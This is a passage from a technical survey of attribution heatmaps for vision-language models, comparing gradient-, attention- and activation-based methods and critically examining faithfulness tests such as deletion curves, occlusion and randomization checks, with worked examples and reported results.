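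A gradient can be zero even for an input that fully determines the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although changing $x$ to 0 would lower $f$ from 1 to 0. Similarly, if a dog in a photograph covers ten patches and any three are enough for the model to recognize it, slightly changing one patch may hardly affect the score.

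Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the real input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \alpha(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in $f$. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness.

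Completeness fixes the total credit but not how it is divided among the inputs. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs. Both have a baseline of zero, and their values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1. Another method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs can be added, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these results is somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several sets of axioms lead to integrated gradients, but each set fixes the path and the class of methods in advance.

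The choice of baseline also affects the map. With a black baseline, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so a black dog gets almost no attribution even if the model relied on it. The method also needs 20 to 300 gradient computations per explanation.

Sundararajan and colleagues also require attributions to be the same for any two networks that always give the same outputs. Integrated gradients meets this requirement, but maps that use attention weights can fail it, since the two networks may have different attention weights. Whether this is a flaw depends on the map's purpose. Someone who wants to know how a particular model reached its answer may want the map to reflect the model's internal process.

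### Passing relevance through the layers

Attention × gradient in one layer misses image information that reaches the answer through the question's tokens. Chefer and colleagues combine it across layers to include these indirect routes. For each layer, they compute

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\left(0,\ \nabla A^{h}\odot A^{h}\right)$$

where $A^h$ is the attention table of head $h$, $\nabla A^h$ is the gradient of the chosen output with respect to that table, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. They argue that a plain average over heads distorts the map because heads differ in importance. With the gradient included, a head that hardly affects the output adds little, however sharp its attention.

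Gradient-based methods set negative values to zero before averaging across heads, so positive and negative contributions can't cancel. If one head contributes 0.4 for a patch and another contributes −0.4, the average is 0.2 rather than zero.

For a model with a single sequence, a relevance table $R$ starts as the identity matrix, which means that each token is relevant only to itself. Each layer then updates it:

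$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

Suppose $\bar{A}$ gives the dog patch 0.3 in the row for the word "dog" in the first layer. In the second layer, the answer's row has 0.5 for the word "dog" and 0.007 for the wall. The dog patch's relevance to the answer is then 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the wall's is 0.007, even though the answer's position never attended to the dog patch directly. This resembles attention rollout, but the gradients make the result specific to a particular output.

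Models with separate text and image streams need a table for each combination of modalities. The tables within a modality start as identity matrices, and those between modalities start at zero. When text attends to the image, the update is

$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar{R}^{tt})^{\top}\bar{A}\,\bar{R}^{ii}$$

where $t$ stands for text and $i$ for image. $\bar{R}^{tt}$ and $\bar{R}^{ii}$ account for the mixing that has already happened within each modality. In each of these tables, Chefer and colleagues scale the relevance a token has gathered from other tokens to sum to one, then add one for the token itself. Later self-attention among the text tokens passes the image relevance on through $R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + \bar{A}R^{ti}$. If the image tokens have already absorbed text, a further rule returns some relevance to the words.

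Huang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation*, object that these updates give attention and the residual connection fixed weights, regardless of their importance. They replace the single-sequence update with $R \leftarrow \alpha R + (1-\alpha)\bar{A}R$ and estimate $\alpha$ by multiplying the tokens' vectors before and after attention by their gradients. This makes the balance depend on the input, but each layer still has only one $\alpha$ for all its tokens. They also argue that multiplying by the gradient might help because the gradient indicates importance when an activation is small, and the activation itself does when it is large. This is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that the product measures influence.

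### From one answer to generated text

Chefer and colleagues tested their method on models that choose a single answer or label, whereas a generative VLM produces many tokens, each with its own gradients. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* computes a separate attention × gradient map for each token and layer. The maps vary so much that the paper calls interpreting them "more of an art than a science". Two newer methods combine such maps automatically.

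GLIMPSE, the method of Shen, begins with the same clipped product of attention and gradient but replaces the plain head average with weights:

$$w_h = \mathrm{softmax}_h\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i,j}\max(0,\ \nabla A^h_{ij}A^h_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(0,\ \nabla A^h_{ij})}\right)$$

The fraction is large when a head's attention falls where the gradient is most positive. For the head in the three-patch example, it is 0.407 / 2.01 = 0.20. A second head with the same gradients but 0.7 of its attention on the dog and 0.2 on the wall would have a fraction of 0.70. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the setting Shen uses, the first head has a weight of 27% and the second 73%.

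GLIMPSE also weights layers by the size of their gradients and by their depth. Under the depth rule alone, a layer counts about 7.4 times as much as one ten layers earlier. The method then combines the maps of the generated tokens, weighting each map by the model's confidence in the token multiplied by the token's relevance to the prompt.

DEX-AR uses the gradient without multiplying it by the attention weight. In the three-patch example, its clipped values would be 0.01, 2 and 0. Each value measures how much the score would rise if the head gave that patch more attention, even if it currently gives it almost none. A region may therefore appear bright even if the model made little or no use of it.

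The method scores each head by subtracting its largest gradient for any text token from its largest gradient for any image token, and drops the head if the result is negative. In the example, where the largest image gradient is 2, the head's weight would be 1.5 if the largest text gradient were 0.5, and the head would be dropped if it were 3. The same comparison across all heads and layers determines each generated token's weight. In one caption, the tokenizer splits "suitcase" into "suit" and "case". The map for "suit" marks a pile of suitcases, while the map for "case" is nearly empty because "suit" already makes "case" predictable.

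*DEX-AR* gets a gradient for each layer by applying the model's final vocabulary projection to that layer's vector and differentiating the resulting word score. This is fast, but it leaves out everything later layers do with the information, such as amplifying or cancelling it. A gradient from the model's actual output would include those effects.

### Token activation maps

Token activation maps (TAM) are made from the final vectors of the image tokens, without attention weights or gradients. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes each vector and applies the part of the vocabulary projection that scores the chosen word. The result indicates how strongly the model would predict that word from the image token itself.

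These maps often also show objects from earlier in the sentence. In one example, the map for "fork" highlights the plate that the caption has already mentioned. TAM averages the maps of the earlier words, giving more weight to words related to the current one. It then scales this average to fit the current map and subtracts it from that map. To remove isolated bright spots, it sorts the nine values in each 3 × 3 window of tokens and averages them, giving the most weight to those near the median. Li and colleagues call the subtraction "estimated causal inference", but it doesn't intervene on the model.

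TAM shows what the image tokens contain, not which of that information was used to produce the answer. The image tokens' final vectors can't affect the answer's score because no attention layer follows them. In a LLaVA-type model, the image tokens also can't attend to the text. *DEX-AR* points out that the unfiltered map for "cat" is therefore the same for both uses of the word in "A gray cat is sitting next to an orange cat", while its own maps mark a different cat each time.

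### What the developers' own tests found

The results below come from authors testing their own methods, so they chose the settings and implemented the competing methods themselves.

Shen tested GLIMPSE on Qwen2.5-VL-32B using questions for which at least three people had marked the important image regions. The first column of numbers measures agreement with those people as the heatmap's average value at the places they marked most strongly, in standard deviations above the heatmap's mean. The deletion test removed the highest-ranked patches and tracked the model's confidence in its original response, so lower scores are better. The insertion test restored patches to a blurred image, so higher scores are better.

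| Method | Agreement with people | Deletion, top 5% | Deletion, top 30% | Insertion, top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attention | 0.485 | 0.904 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Attention rollout | −0.082 | 0.975 | 0.901 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.267 | 0.945 | 0.782 | 0.251 |
| Chefer relevancy, all layers | −0.205 | 0.979 | 0.896 | 0.194 |
| Chefer relevancy, last 12 layers | 0.591 | 0.937 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
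| GLIMPSE | 1.014 | 0.855 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| People's maps | | 0.852 | 0.589 | 0.502 |

GLIMPSE did best among the automatic methods, but gradients alone don't explain its lead, because mean attention beat two gradient-based methods, Grad-CAM and all-layer relevancy, on the deletion test. Shen attributes the poor all-layer result to noise that builds up in deep models, and using only the last 12 layers improved it considerably.

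GLIMPSE's advantage depends heavily on the depth rule. Without it, agreement with people fell from 1.014 to −0.210, whereas replacing the gradient-based head weights with a simple average lowered it only to 0.950. Shen didn't give mean attention the same depth and token weights, so the comparison can't show how much of GLIMPSE's lead comes from those weights. Shen also reports the settings that performed best, which favours GLIMPSE.

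*DEX-AR* reports tests on four VLMs with 5,000 ImageNet images and 1,000 questions from VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. The tests replaced up to 90% of the pixels with the dataset's average colour and measured the perplexity of the correct answer. A higher score is better when the map's brightest regions are replaced first, because the correct answer should quickly become less likely, and a lower score is better when the darkest regions are replaced first. The overlap column compares the maps with object outlines in another set of photographs. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5.

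| Method | ImageNet, brightest first | ImageNet, darkest first | VQAv2, brightest first | Overlap with objects | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attention | 2.17 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 19.1% | 0.45 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.43 | 1.10 | 0.91 | 28.9% | 0.66 |
| Chefer relevancy | 2.06 | 1.03 | 0.93 | 21.0% | 6.20 |
| Attention × gradient | 1.94 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 24.2% | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.63 | 1.52 | 0.91 | not given | 8.20 |
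| TAM | 1.82 | 1.03 | not given | not given | not given |
| DEX-AR | 2.31 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 36.3% | 0.71 |

Mean attention had the lowest overlap with objects, but only DEX-AR beat it on the ImageNet test that removes each map's brightest regions first. Grad-CAM had the second-highest overlap but scored 1.43 on that test, well below mean attention. Choosing a map because it overlaps well with the object could therefore mean choosing the less faithful one.

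The same caution applies to TAM. Li and colleagues tested it on Qwen2-VL-2B, where its overlap with the objects named in captions was 27.4%, compared with 21.2% for Grad-CAM and 8.2% for mean attention. They say they measured plausibility rather than faithfulness because removing parts of the image changes the text a VLM generates. The removal tests in GLIMPSE and DEX-AR avoid this problem by keeping the text fixed and measuring its probability. On the ImageNet test above, TAM scored below mean attention.

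The differences between methods on VQAv2 are too small to support much of a ranking. Under the formula in *DEX-AR*, a map would score 0.90 if removing its brightest regions left perplexity unchanged. Every method scored between 0.88 and 0.93, so the answers on VQAv2 may have depended little on the regions any of the maps highlighted.

A high score for one removal order can also be misleading. On BakLLaVA, a relative of LLaVA, integrated gradients scored 13.50 on ImageNet when the brightest regions of the heatmap were removed first, above mean attention's 11.47. But it scored 12.77 when the darkest were removed first, so reversing the order barely changed the score. DEX-AR's two scores were much further apart, at 18.10 and 2.48.

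Two details of these tests complicate the comparison. *DEX-AR* computes Chefer relevancy by adding the heads together before removing negative values, whereas Chefer and colleagues remove the negative values first. The tests also measure the probability of the correct answer, while the maps explain the words the model chose, so a faithful map of a wrong answer can score badly.

### Cost, access and unexplained highlights

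Gradient-based maps needn't be slow to compute for short answers. DEX-AR takes 0.71 seconds per image, close to the 0.45 seconds for mean attention. But GLIMPSE needs one backward pass per generated token, so a long answer such as a 2,000-token chain of reasoning takes 2,000 passes. TAM needs no backward pass, and it works with FlashAttention because it doesn't require the attention weights.

All these methods, like mean attention, need access to the model's internals. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* could produce maps for ChartGemma, Janus and LLaVA, whose weights are public, but for GPT-4o and Gemini it could only compare answers.

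Even with full access to the model, a strange highlight is hard to interpret. *DEX-AR* shows maps that highlight sky and water for a boat, and railway tracks for a train, and attributes them to misleading associations the models learned in training. That may be right, or the maps may misrepresent what the models used. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they found no empirical test that could tell whether a strange result came from the model, the attribution method, or changes made to the image.

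## How can a heatmap be tested for faithfulness?

Most tests of faithfulness involve changing the regions that a heatmap highlights and running the model again. If the answer stays the same when all of those regions are removed, the heatmap may be wrong. But the regions may also have been removed badly, or the model may never have needed the image. Much of the work in testing heatmaps is telling these explanations apart.

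### Deletion and insertion curves

The most common tests are the deletion and insertion curves of Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*. The deletion test works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original image and record the probability of its answer.
2. Replace the pixels that the map ranks highest with a constant colour.
3. Run the model again and record the new probability.
4. Continue down the ranking until no original pixels are left.
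5. Plot the probability against the fraction of the image removed, and measure the area under the curve.

In the deletion test, a small area under the probability curve is good because it means that the probability dropped sharply early on. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is good.

Suppose an image has four patches, A to D. One map ranks them A, B, C, D, and another ranks them D, C, B, A.

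| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.375 |
| D first | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.695 |

The area under the curve equals its average height. For the first map, the midpoints between neighbouring values are 0.7, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.15, which average 0.375. The first map is more faithful because removing its top patch lowers the answer's probability by 0.4, compared with 0.02 for the second map.

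If both tests use the same fill, the table also gives the insertion curves. The first map's insertion test restores A first, which produces the same images as the second row read from right to left (0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.88, 0.9), so its insertion area is 0.695. The tests therefore check whether the model needs the regions a map ranks highest (deletion) or lowest (insertion).

The area under the curve is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on the model's starting probability. If that probability is 0.45 instead of 0.9 and falls in the same proportions, the area is halved even though the map is the same. Areas are useful for comparing several maps of the same answers, preferably including a random map.

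For a VLM, the test also needs a way to score text. *Saliency-R1* (2026) keeps the model's original response and measures its average log-likelihood, $\ell$, after removing 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels. It rescales the result so that a blank image scores 0 and the original image scores 1:

$$\frac{\ell(\text{altered}) - \ell(\text{blank})}{\ell(\text{original}) - \ell(\text{blank})}$$

If $\ell$ is −0.2 for the original image, −1.2 for a blank one and −0.9 after deletion, the score is 0.3. The rescaling makes responses comparable, but it becomes unstable when blanking the image hardly lowers the likelihood, because the denominator is then close to zero.

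*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) scores only the object words in a caption, so words like "the" don't dilute the result. It masks at most 30% of the image, because beyond that the size of the mask and how unnatural the image looks can dominate the score.

### Did the answer change?

*AnswerMap* uses a simpler test. It divides the image into an 8 × 8 grid, greys out the eight cells where the map is highest, and asks the question again. The score is the share of previously correct answers that change. It repeats the test with eight random cells as a control, which is essential because any damage to an image changes some answers. A second control chooses randomly only from cells that none of the tested maps selected, and another run blurs the cells instead of greying them.

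The result is easy to understand, and the test works without access to probabilities. However, the test is coarse, because an answer whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55 usually counts as unchanged. If the evidence is a street sign that fits in one cell, the test also masks seven cells that don't contain the sign, and masking those may itself change the answer.

Measuring the model's scores can reveal effects too small to change its answer. *R³Sieve* (2026) reports a test of Qwen3-VL-4B on 115 questions about the attributes of objects. The test compared greying the object's region with greying an equally large region elsewhere, and measured the margin between the correct option's score and that of the best alternative. Greying the object lowered the margin by 13.32 more than greying the other region did. On the 15 questions that the model had answered wrongly, the extra drop was still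 1.47, which a test limited to correct answers would miss.

The same paper reports that blurring the background and leaving the object intact corrected more answers than it made wrong. So when removing a region changes the answer, the region may have been a distraction rather than evidence the model needed.

### One patch at a time

Patch-by-patch occlusion tests a heatmap by hiding each image patch in turn, with the rest left visible, and measuring how far the answer's probability falls. The faithfulness score is the rank correlation between these drops and the heatmap's values.

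In the four-patch example, hiding A alone lowers the probability by 0.4 and hiding D alone lowers it by 0.02. Suppose hiding B lowers it by 0.2 and hiding C by 0.05. A heatmap that ranks the patches A, B, C, D has a rank correlation of 1 with these drops. The ranking A, C, B, D has a correlation of 0.8, and the reverse order, D, C, B, A, has a correlation of −1.

This takes one run per patch plus one for the original image, which is 577 runs for LLaVA-1.5 and 65 for an 8 × 8 grid. With hundreds of patches, most drops are tiny and their order is largely noise. A map that highlights the one important patch can therefore have a low correlation if it ranks unimportant patches, such as patches of sky, in a different order.

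The size of a drop also depends on whether the test lets the model redistribute its attention. In the earlier three-patch example, masking the wall raised the score for "brown" from 0.307 to 1.000 because the wall's attention shifted to the other patches. If the other weights had stayed fixed, masking the wall would have lowered the score to 0.300.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, test language models with both fixed and recomputed attention. Fixed attention isolates what a token contributed in the original run, which is what a heatmap is supposed to explain, while recomputed attention measures how the model behaves without the token. Either test is legitimate, but a paper has to specify which it used, since their results can differ even in the direction of an effect.

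### What fills the hole?

Removing a region from an image means putting something else in its place. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region restored to a plain canvas, which a classifier may label "balloon" because of its outline. They start insertion from a blurred image to avoid such edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings.

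The choice of fill can change the scores a great deal. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) keeps a small part of an image, fills in the rest and measures how closely an image encoder's summary of the result matches its summary of the original. With identical masks on ten images, the average similarity was 0.740 with grey fill and 0.918 with blur. (The masks had been optimized for blur, which explains part of the gap.)

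*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) objects that images look unnatural when the removed region is filled with an average colour or blur, and uses a generative model to fill in a plausible background instead. The resulting images look more natural, but the model may put back the kind of object that was removed. For example, if a dog is removed but its leash is still visible, the model may well generate another dog.

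Unnatural images can also reverse a ranking, and *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) reports that they often make inferior maps score better. If a map's brightest pixels are scattered over the whole picture, deleting a few of them speckles the image, which may confuse the model without removing any object. This may be why integrated gradients scored almost as well on BakLLaVA when the test removed the map's darkest regions first instead of its brightest.

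A map's shape also affects its score. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that deletion favours sharp maps because it rewards a fast drop, while insertion favours spread-out maps because they restore more of the surrounding information. Blurring a heatmap before display could therefore worsen its deletion score and improve its insertion score without any change to the model. The paper argues for deletion over insertion because deletion's first steps stay close to the real image.

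Some tests use the map's values directly instead of its ranking, by keeping each token with a probability equal to its score. Huang and Chan show that this favours maps with higher average scores, which keep more of the input. For example, a map with values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 keeps 2.4 patches on average. Squaring the values leaves the ranking unchanged but keeps only 1.64. Their remedy is to raise every map's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that all maps keep the same expected share:

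$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, $m$ is the number of tokens and $\pi$ is the target share. They tested this on text, but image overlays have the same problem, because their average brightness depends on the colour scaling.

### Necessary or sufficient

Suppose a model is asked "Is there a dog?" about a photograph of two dogs. The probability of "yes" is 0.9 if either or both dogs are visible and 0.1 if neither is. Patch-by-patch occlusion gives each dog a score of zero, because the other dog is sufficient to keep the probability at 0.9. A deletion curve stays flat until the second dog is removed.

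The question "Are the two mugs the same colour?" is the opposite case. Each mug is necessary to answer it, but neither is sufficient. Occlusion works well here because hiding either mug makes the question unanswerable, but an insertion curve stays flat until both mugs have been restored.

A map that marks both dogs and a map that marks both mugs are each reasonable explanations, but no single test rewards both maps. This is a good reason to report deletion and insertion scores together. A map that does badly on one test and well on the other isn't necessarily unfaithful.

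*AnswerMap* builds its own maps by testing which parts of an image are sufficient for the model to find an object. It cuts the image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip alone, and records the probability that the model finds the object there. Each cell's value is the product of its row and column probabilities. In an image with two dogs, the map highlights both, but if they stand in different rows and columns, it also highlights the two empty cells where one dog's row crosses the other's column.

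### Does the region help or hurt the answer?

A large effect isn't necessarily a supporting one. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, check the direction. They find the input $x^*$ with the largest score, ignoring its sign, then remove it and measure the loss of confidence in the predicted answer $\hat{y}$:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

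If the score is positive, $\Delta C$ should be positive too, because losing supporting evidence lowers confidence. Opposite signs count as a violation. In the three-patch example, the attention map would fail because its brightest patch is the wall, while attention × gradient would pass because its brightest patch is the dog.

The table gives average results for the study's two transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, which answer questions about images. The last column is the average loss of confidence after removing the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the inputs.

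| Method | Violations | Loss of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 46.8% | 0.028 |
| Raw attention | 45.4% | 0.136 |
| Attention × vector length | 42.3% | 0.146 |
| Attention rollout | 43.4% | 0.073 |
| Integrated gradients | 41.9% | 0.120 |
| Chefer relevancy | 21.2% | 0.318 |

Raw attention selected inputs that mattered much more than random ones. But its highest-scoring input worked against the answer almost as often as a randomly chosen one did. Liu and colleagues think this happens because attention weights are never negative.

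An experiment on VQAv2 supports this explanation. The violation rate was 40% for raw attention and 6% for attention × gradient. Using only the gradient's sign gave 27%, and using only its size gave 25%, so both helped.

These percentages are dated because the models chose from a fixed list of answers and received objects cut out by a detector, whereas a current VLM writes text and receives a grid of patches. But the violation rate rose as Liu and colleagues added layers to smaller text models, so there is little reason to expect deep VLMs to do better. The test is still useful, though it is crude because it examines one input per example and counts a tiny effect in the wrong direction as much as a large one.

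### When the model doesn't need the image

A VLM may answer "yellow" to "What colour is the banana?" without using the photograph. Deleting any region of the image then leaves the probability of "yellow" almost unchanged, so every heatmap has a flat deletion curve.

*Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026) gives a real example with the question "Is there a tennis racket?" The deletion curve stayed nearly flat even when the map was a box that a person had drawn around the racket. In the extreme case, where a model is certain of its answer from the text alone, every map, even a random one, gets a deletion area of 1, the worst possible score, and an insertion area of 1, the best possible score.

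Their results contain a close approximation. For Qwen2.5-VL on RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects, the insertion area minus the deletion area was between −0.003 and 0.007 for all eight explanation methods, and −0.002 for random maps. Language may not be the only cause, because they filled removed regions with a heavy blur, which could leave large objects recognizable. Running the model on a completely blank image would help separate the effects of language and blur.

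Ky and colleagues propose a measure of synergy, the effect that image and text have together beyond their separate effects. It needs a method that ranks words as well as patches. For the top fraction $k$ of each, $I_k$ and $T_k$, they compute

$$\mathrm{syn}_{\text{del}}(k) = f(I \setminus I_k, T \setminus T_k) - f(I \setminus I_k, T) - f(I, T \setminus T_k) + f(I, T)$$

$$\mathrm{syn}_{\text{ins}}(k) = f(I_\emptyset \cup I_k, T_\emptyset \cup T_k) - f(I_\emptyset \cup I_k, T_\emptyset) - f(I_\emptyset, T_\emptyset \cup T_k) + f(I_\emptyset, T_\emptyset)$$

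$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{syn}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 \left(\mathrm{syn}_{\text{del}}(k) + \mathrm{syn}_{\text{ins}}(k)\right)dk$$

where $f$ is the probability of the answer, $I_\emptyset$ is the blurred image and $T_\emptyset$ is the question with its words masked. The next table works out the deletion part for one step in three invented cases, assuming that the method has found the right patches and words.

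| | Nothing removed | Patches removed | Words removed | Both removed | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| The text is enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 |

The first case earns a high score, as it should. In the second, every map scores about zero, so the question no longer distorts the comparison. The measure fails in the third case, where both the image and the text contain the answer, as in "What animal is in this photo of a dog?" A method that finds both gets a strongly negative score, worse than one that finds neither. The formula therefore penalizes a perfect map when image and text are completely redundant, although Ky and colleagues present their measure as the solution to such redundancy. Their choice of datasets designed to prevent answers from text alone probably matters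 as much as the formula.

The comparison covered eight methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and a 2-billion-parameter InternVL model. CVBench and MMStar are sets of multiple-choice questions about images. The last column shows each method's advantage over random maps, statistically adjusted for model, dataset and question.

| Method | CVBench | MMStar | RePOPE | Adjusted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
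| AttnLRP | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| Attention rollout | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.028 |
| Rollout with gradients | 0.110 | 0.137 | 0.081 | 0.026 |
| Input × gradient | 0.092 | 0.112 | 0.083 | 0.017 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.016 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.075 | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.011 |
| TAM | 0.082 | 0.114 | 0.070 | 0.008 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.074 | 0.102 | 0.079 | 0.008 |
| Random | 0.069 | 0.096 | 0.068 | 0 |

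The top three methods, all adapted from attention-based techniques, beat TAM and LLaVA-CAM, the two methods built for VLMs. AttnLRP passes relevance backward from the output through the layers, using rules designed for attention. Ky and colleagues suspect that TAM and LLaVA-CAM act mainly as object detectors, so their maps look right without reflecting how the model combined image and text.

The differences are statistically significant but small. Random maps score about 0.07, and the best method scores 0.03 higher. The Grad-CAM in this study is LLaVA-CAM without its smoothing step, so comparing those two rows mostly tests the effect of smoothing, not a difference between kinds of method. The study ran integrated gradients with 5 steps, although the method's developers recommend 20 to 300. It also didn't include plain mean attention, so the success of rollout and AttnLRP isn't evidence that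 the usual heatmap is faithful.

Ky and colleagues also found almost no agreement (a rank correlation of −0.06) between how the methods ranked on image deletion and insertion tests and how they ranked on the same tests applied to the question's words. They take this as proof that testing one modality at a time fails, but it is weaker evidence than that, because a method may be good at ranking patches and bad at ranking words.

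### Randomizing the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, change the model instead of the image. They replace its learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output down, and recompute the map at each stage. In a separate version, they randomize only one layer and leave the rest intact. If the map stays the same, it can't explain anything the model learned.

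Gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test on image classifiers. Guided backpropagation, a method known for crisp outlines, failed because its maps hardly changed even when the network was entirely random. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced very similar pictures. Integrated gradients gave mixed results. After several rounds of randomization, the signs of the values were unrelated to the original ones, but the outline of a bird was still visible, so someone judging by eye could easily have missed the change.

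A second check is to train a new copy of the model on randomly shuffled labels and compare its maps with the original's. This takes little compute for a small classifier but a great deal for a VLM.

The result of a randomization test depends on how the test measures similarity. After full randomization, the built-in explanation map of *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a medical image classifier, shared only 10.9% of its top patches with the original map, about what chance would give. Yet the two maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which by itself would suggest a clear failure. Smooth, non-negative maps tend to have high cosines regardless of which patches they highlight. For example, the maps (0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24) and (0.24, 0.25, 0.25, 0.26) have a cosine of 0.998 but opposite rankings.

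The test's result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeats the test with images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label, and guided backpropagation passes. When an image has one object on a plain background, heatmaps from a trained model and a random one may highlight the same place because there is nothing else to highlight.

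Attention maps should pass randomization checks easily, because attention weights come directly from learned query and key matrices. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports that randomizing a vision transformer's attention layers destroys its maps. A map dominated by a visual sink would pass for the same reason, even if the sink had no effect on the answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes these checks as necessary but not sufficient.

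### Boxes and human gaze

Many papers skip these tests and instead compare the map with a box around the object or with where people looked. These comparisons take little compute and don't distort the image with grey squares, but they don't use the model's answer at all.

Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognizes a car partly by the road beneath it. A faithful map highlights the road, but a localization score that compares the map with the car's bounding box counts that as an error. The pointing game also measures localization, checking only whether the map's highest point lies inside the box, so it can penalize a faithful map in the same way.

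Comparisons with human gaze measure something closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) compared Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-4-26B with human eye movements on 4,887 scenes. People had either searched each scene for an object or studied it for a memory test, and the models received similar instructions. For the search task, the attention map used the attention weights from the target's name in the prompt to the image. The table gives the average correlation with where people looked while searching, for the attention maps and for maps made from coordinates the model wrote in its answers.

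| | Attention, target present | Written points, target present | Attention, target absent | Written points, target absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The attention maps also matched people better when the model and the people had the same task. For Qwen3-VL with the target present, the search map's correlation was 0.53 with people who were also searching, but 0.13 with people who were memorizing the scene. So the attention weights contain information about the goal.

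Zhang did more than average the attention to make these maps. Zhang subtracted the attention from the rest of the prompt, gave more weight to heads with concentrated attention, and set two corners with attention sinks to zero. Zhang also used a pilot test on 54 other images to select the layers whose maps best matched human gaze. This is a sound way to predict where people look, but it would be circular as evidence of faithfulness, because the procedure removes whatever doesn't resemble human gaze, including anything unusual that the model relied on. Zhang doesn't present the match as evidence of faithfulness, and warns that similar behaviour doesn't imply a similar mechanism.

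Agreement with people is some evidence that a map is faithful. In Shen's deletion test, regions marked by people beat every automatic map, so for those questions the model mostly depended on what people considered important. But a map can also match human gaze without changing much with the task. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares maps from four captioning models, identical except for their encoders and decoders, with the eye movements of 49 people on 200 images. The models with recurrent decoders, an older type, matched people better than those with transformer decoders. Yet their maps were diffuse and hardly changed between describing a scene and describing its social content, while the transformer decoders' maps were sharper and varied more with the task.

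## What have the tests found in vision-language models?

Tests of attention heatmaps in current VLMs have given conflicting results. In some tests, the highlighted regions matter far more to the answer than random regions do, while in others attention does no better than a random map. *AnswerMap* reports both results for the same model, Qwen3-VL-4B.

### Does attention fall where the model points?

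Qwen3-VL can give the coordinates of an object that a person describes in words. *AnswerMap* takes these coordinates as the model's answer for where the object is, and checks whether a heatmap is bright at that point. The score is the AUC, the probability that the map gives the cell containing the point a higher value than a randomly chosen cell. A perfect map scores 1, and chance is 0.5.

The test used 800 descriptions of objects from RefCOCOg, 800 from RefCOCO+, and 334 descriptions of anomalies in photographs from CAVE. The paper's own method, the strip map, shows the model one horizontal or vertical strip of the image at a time.

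| Map | RefCOCOg | RefCOCO+ | CAVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip map | 0.824 | 0.817 | 0.828 |
| TAM | 0.693 | 0.694 | 0.626 |
| Chefer relevancy | 0.656 | 0.689 | 0.668 |
| Patch-by-patch occlusion | 0.649 | 0.654 | 0.644 |
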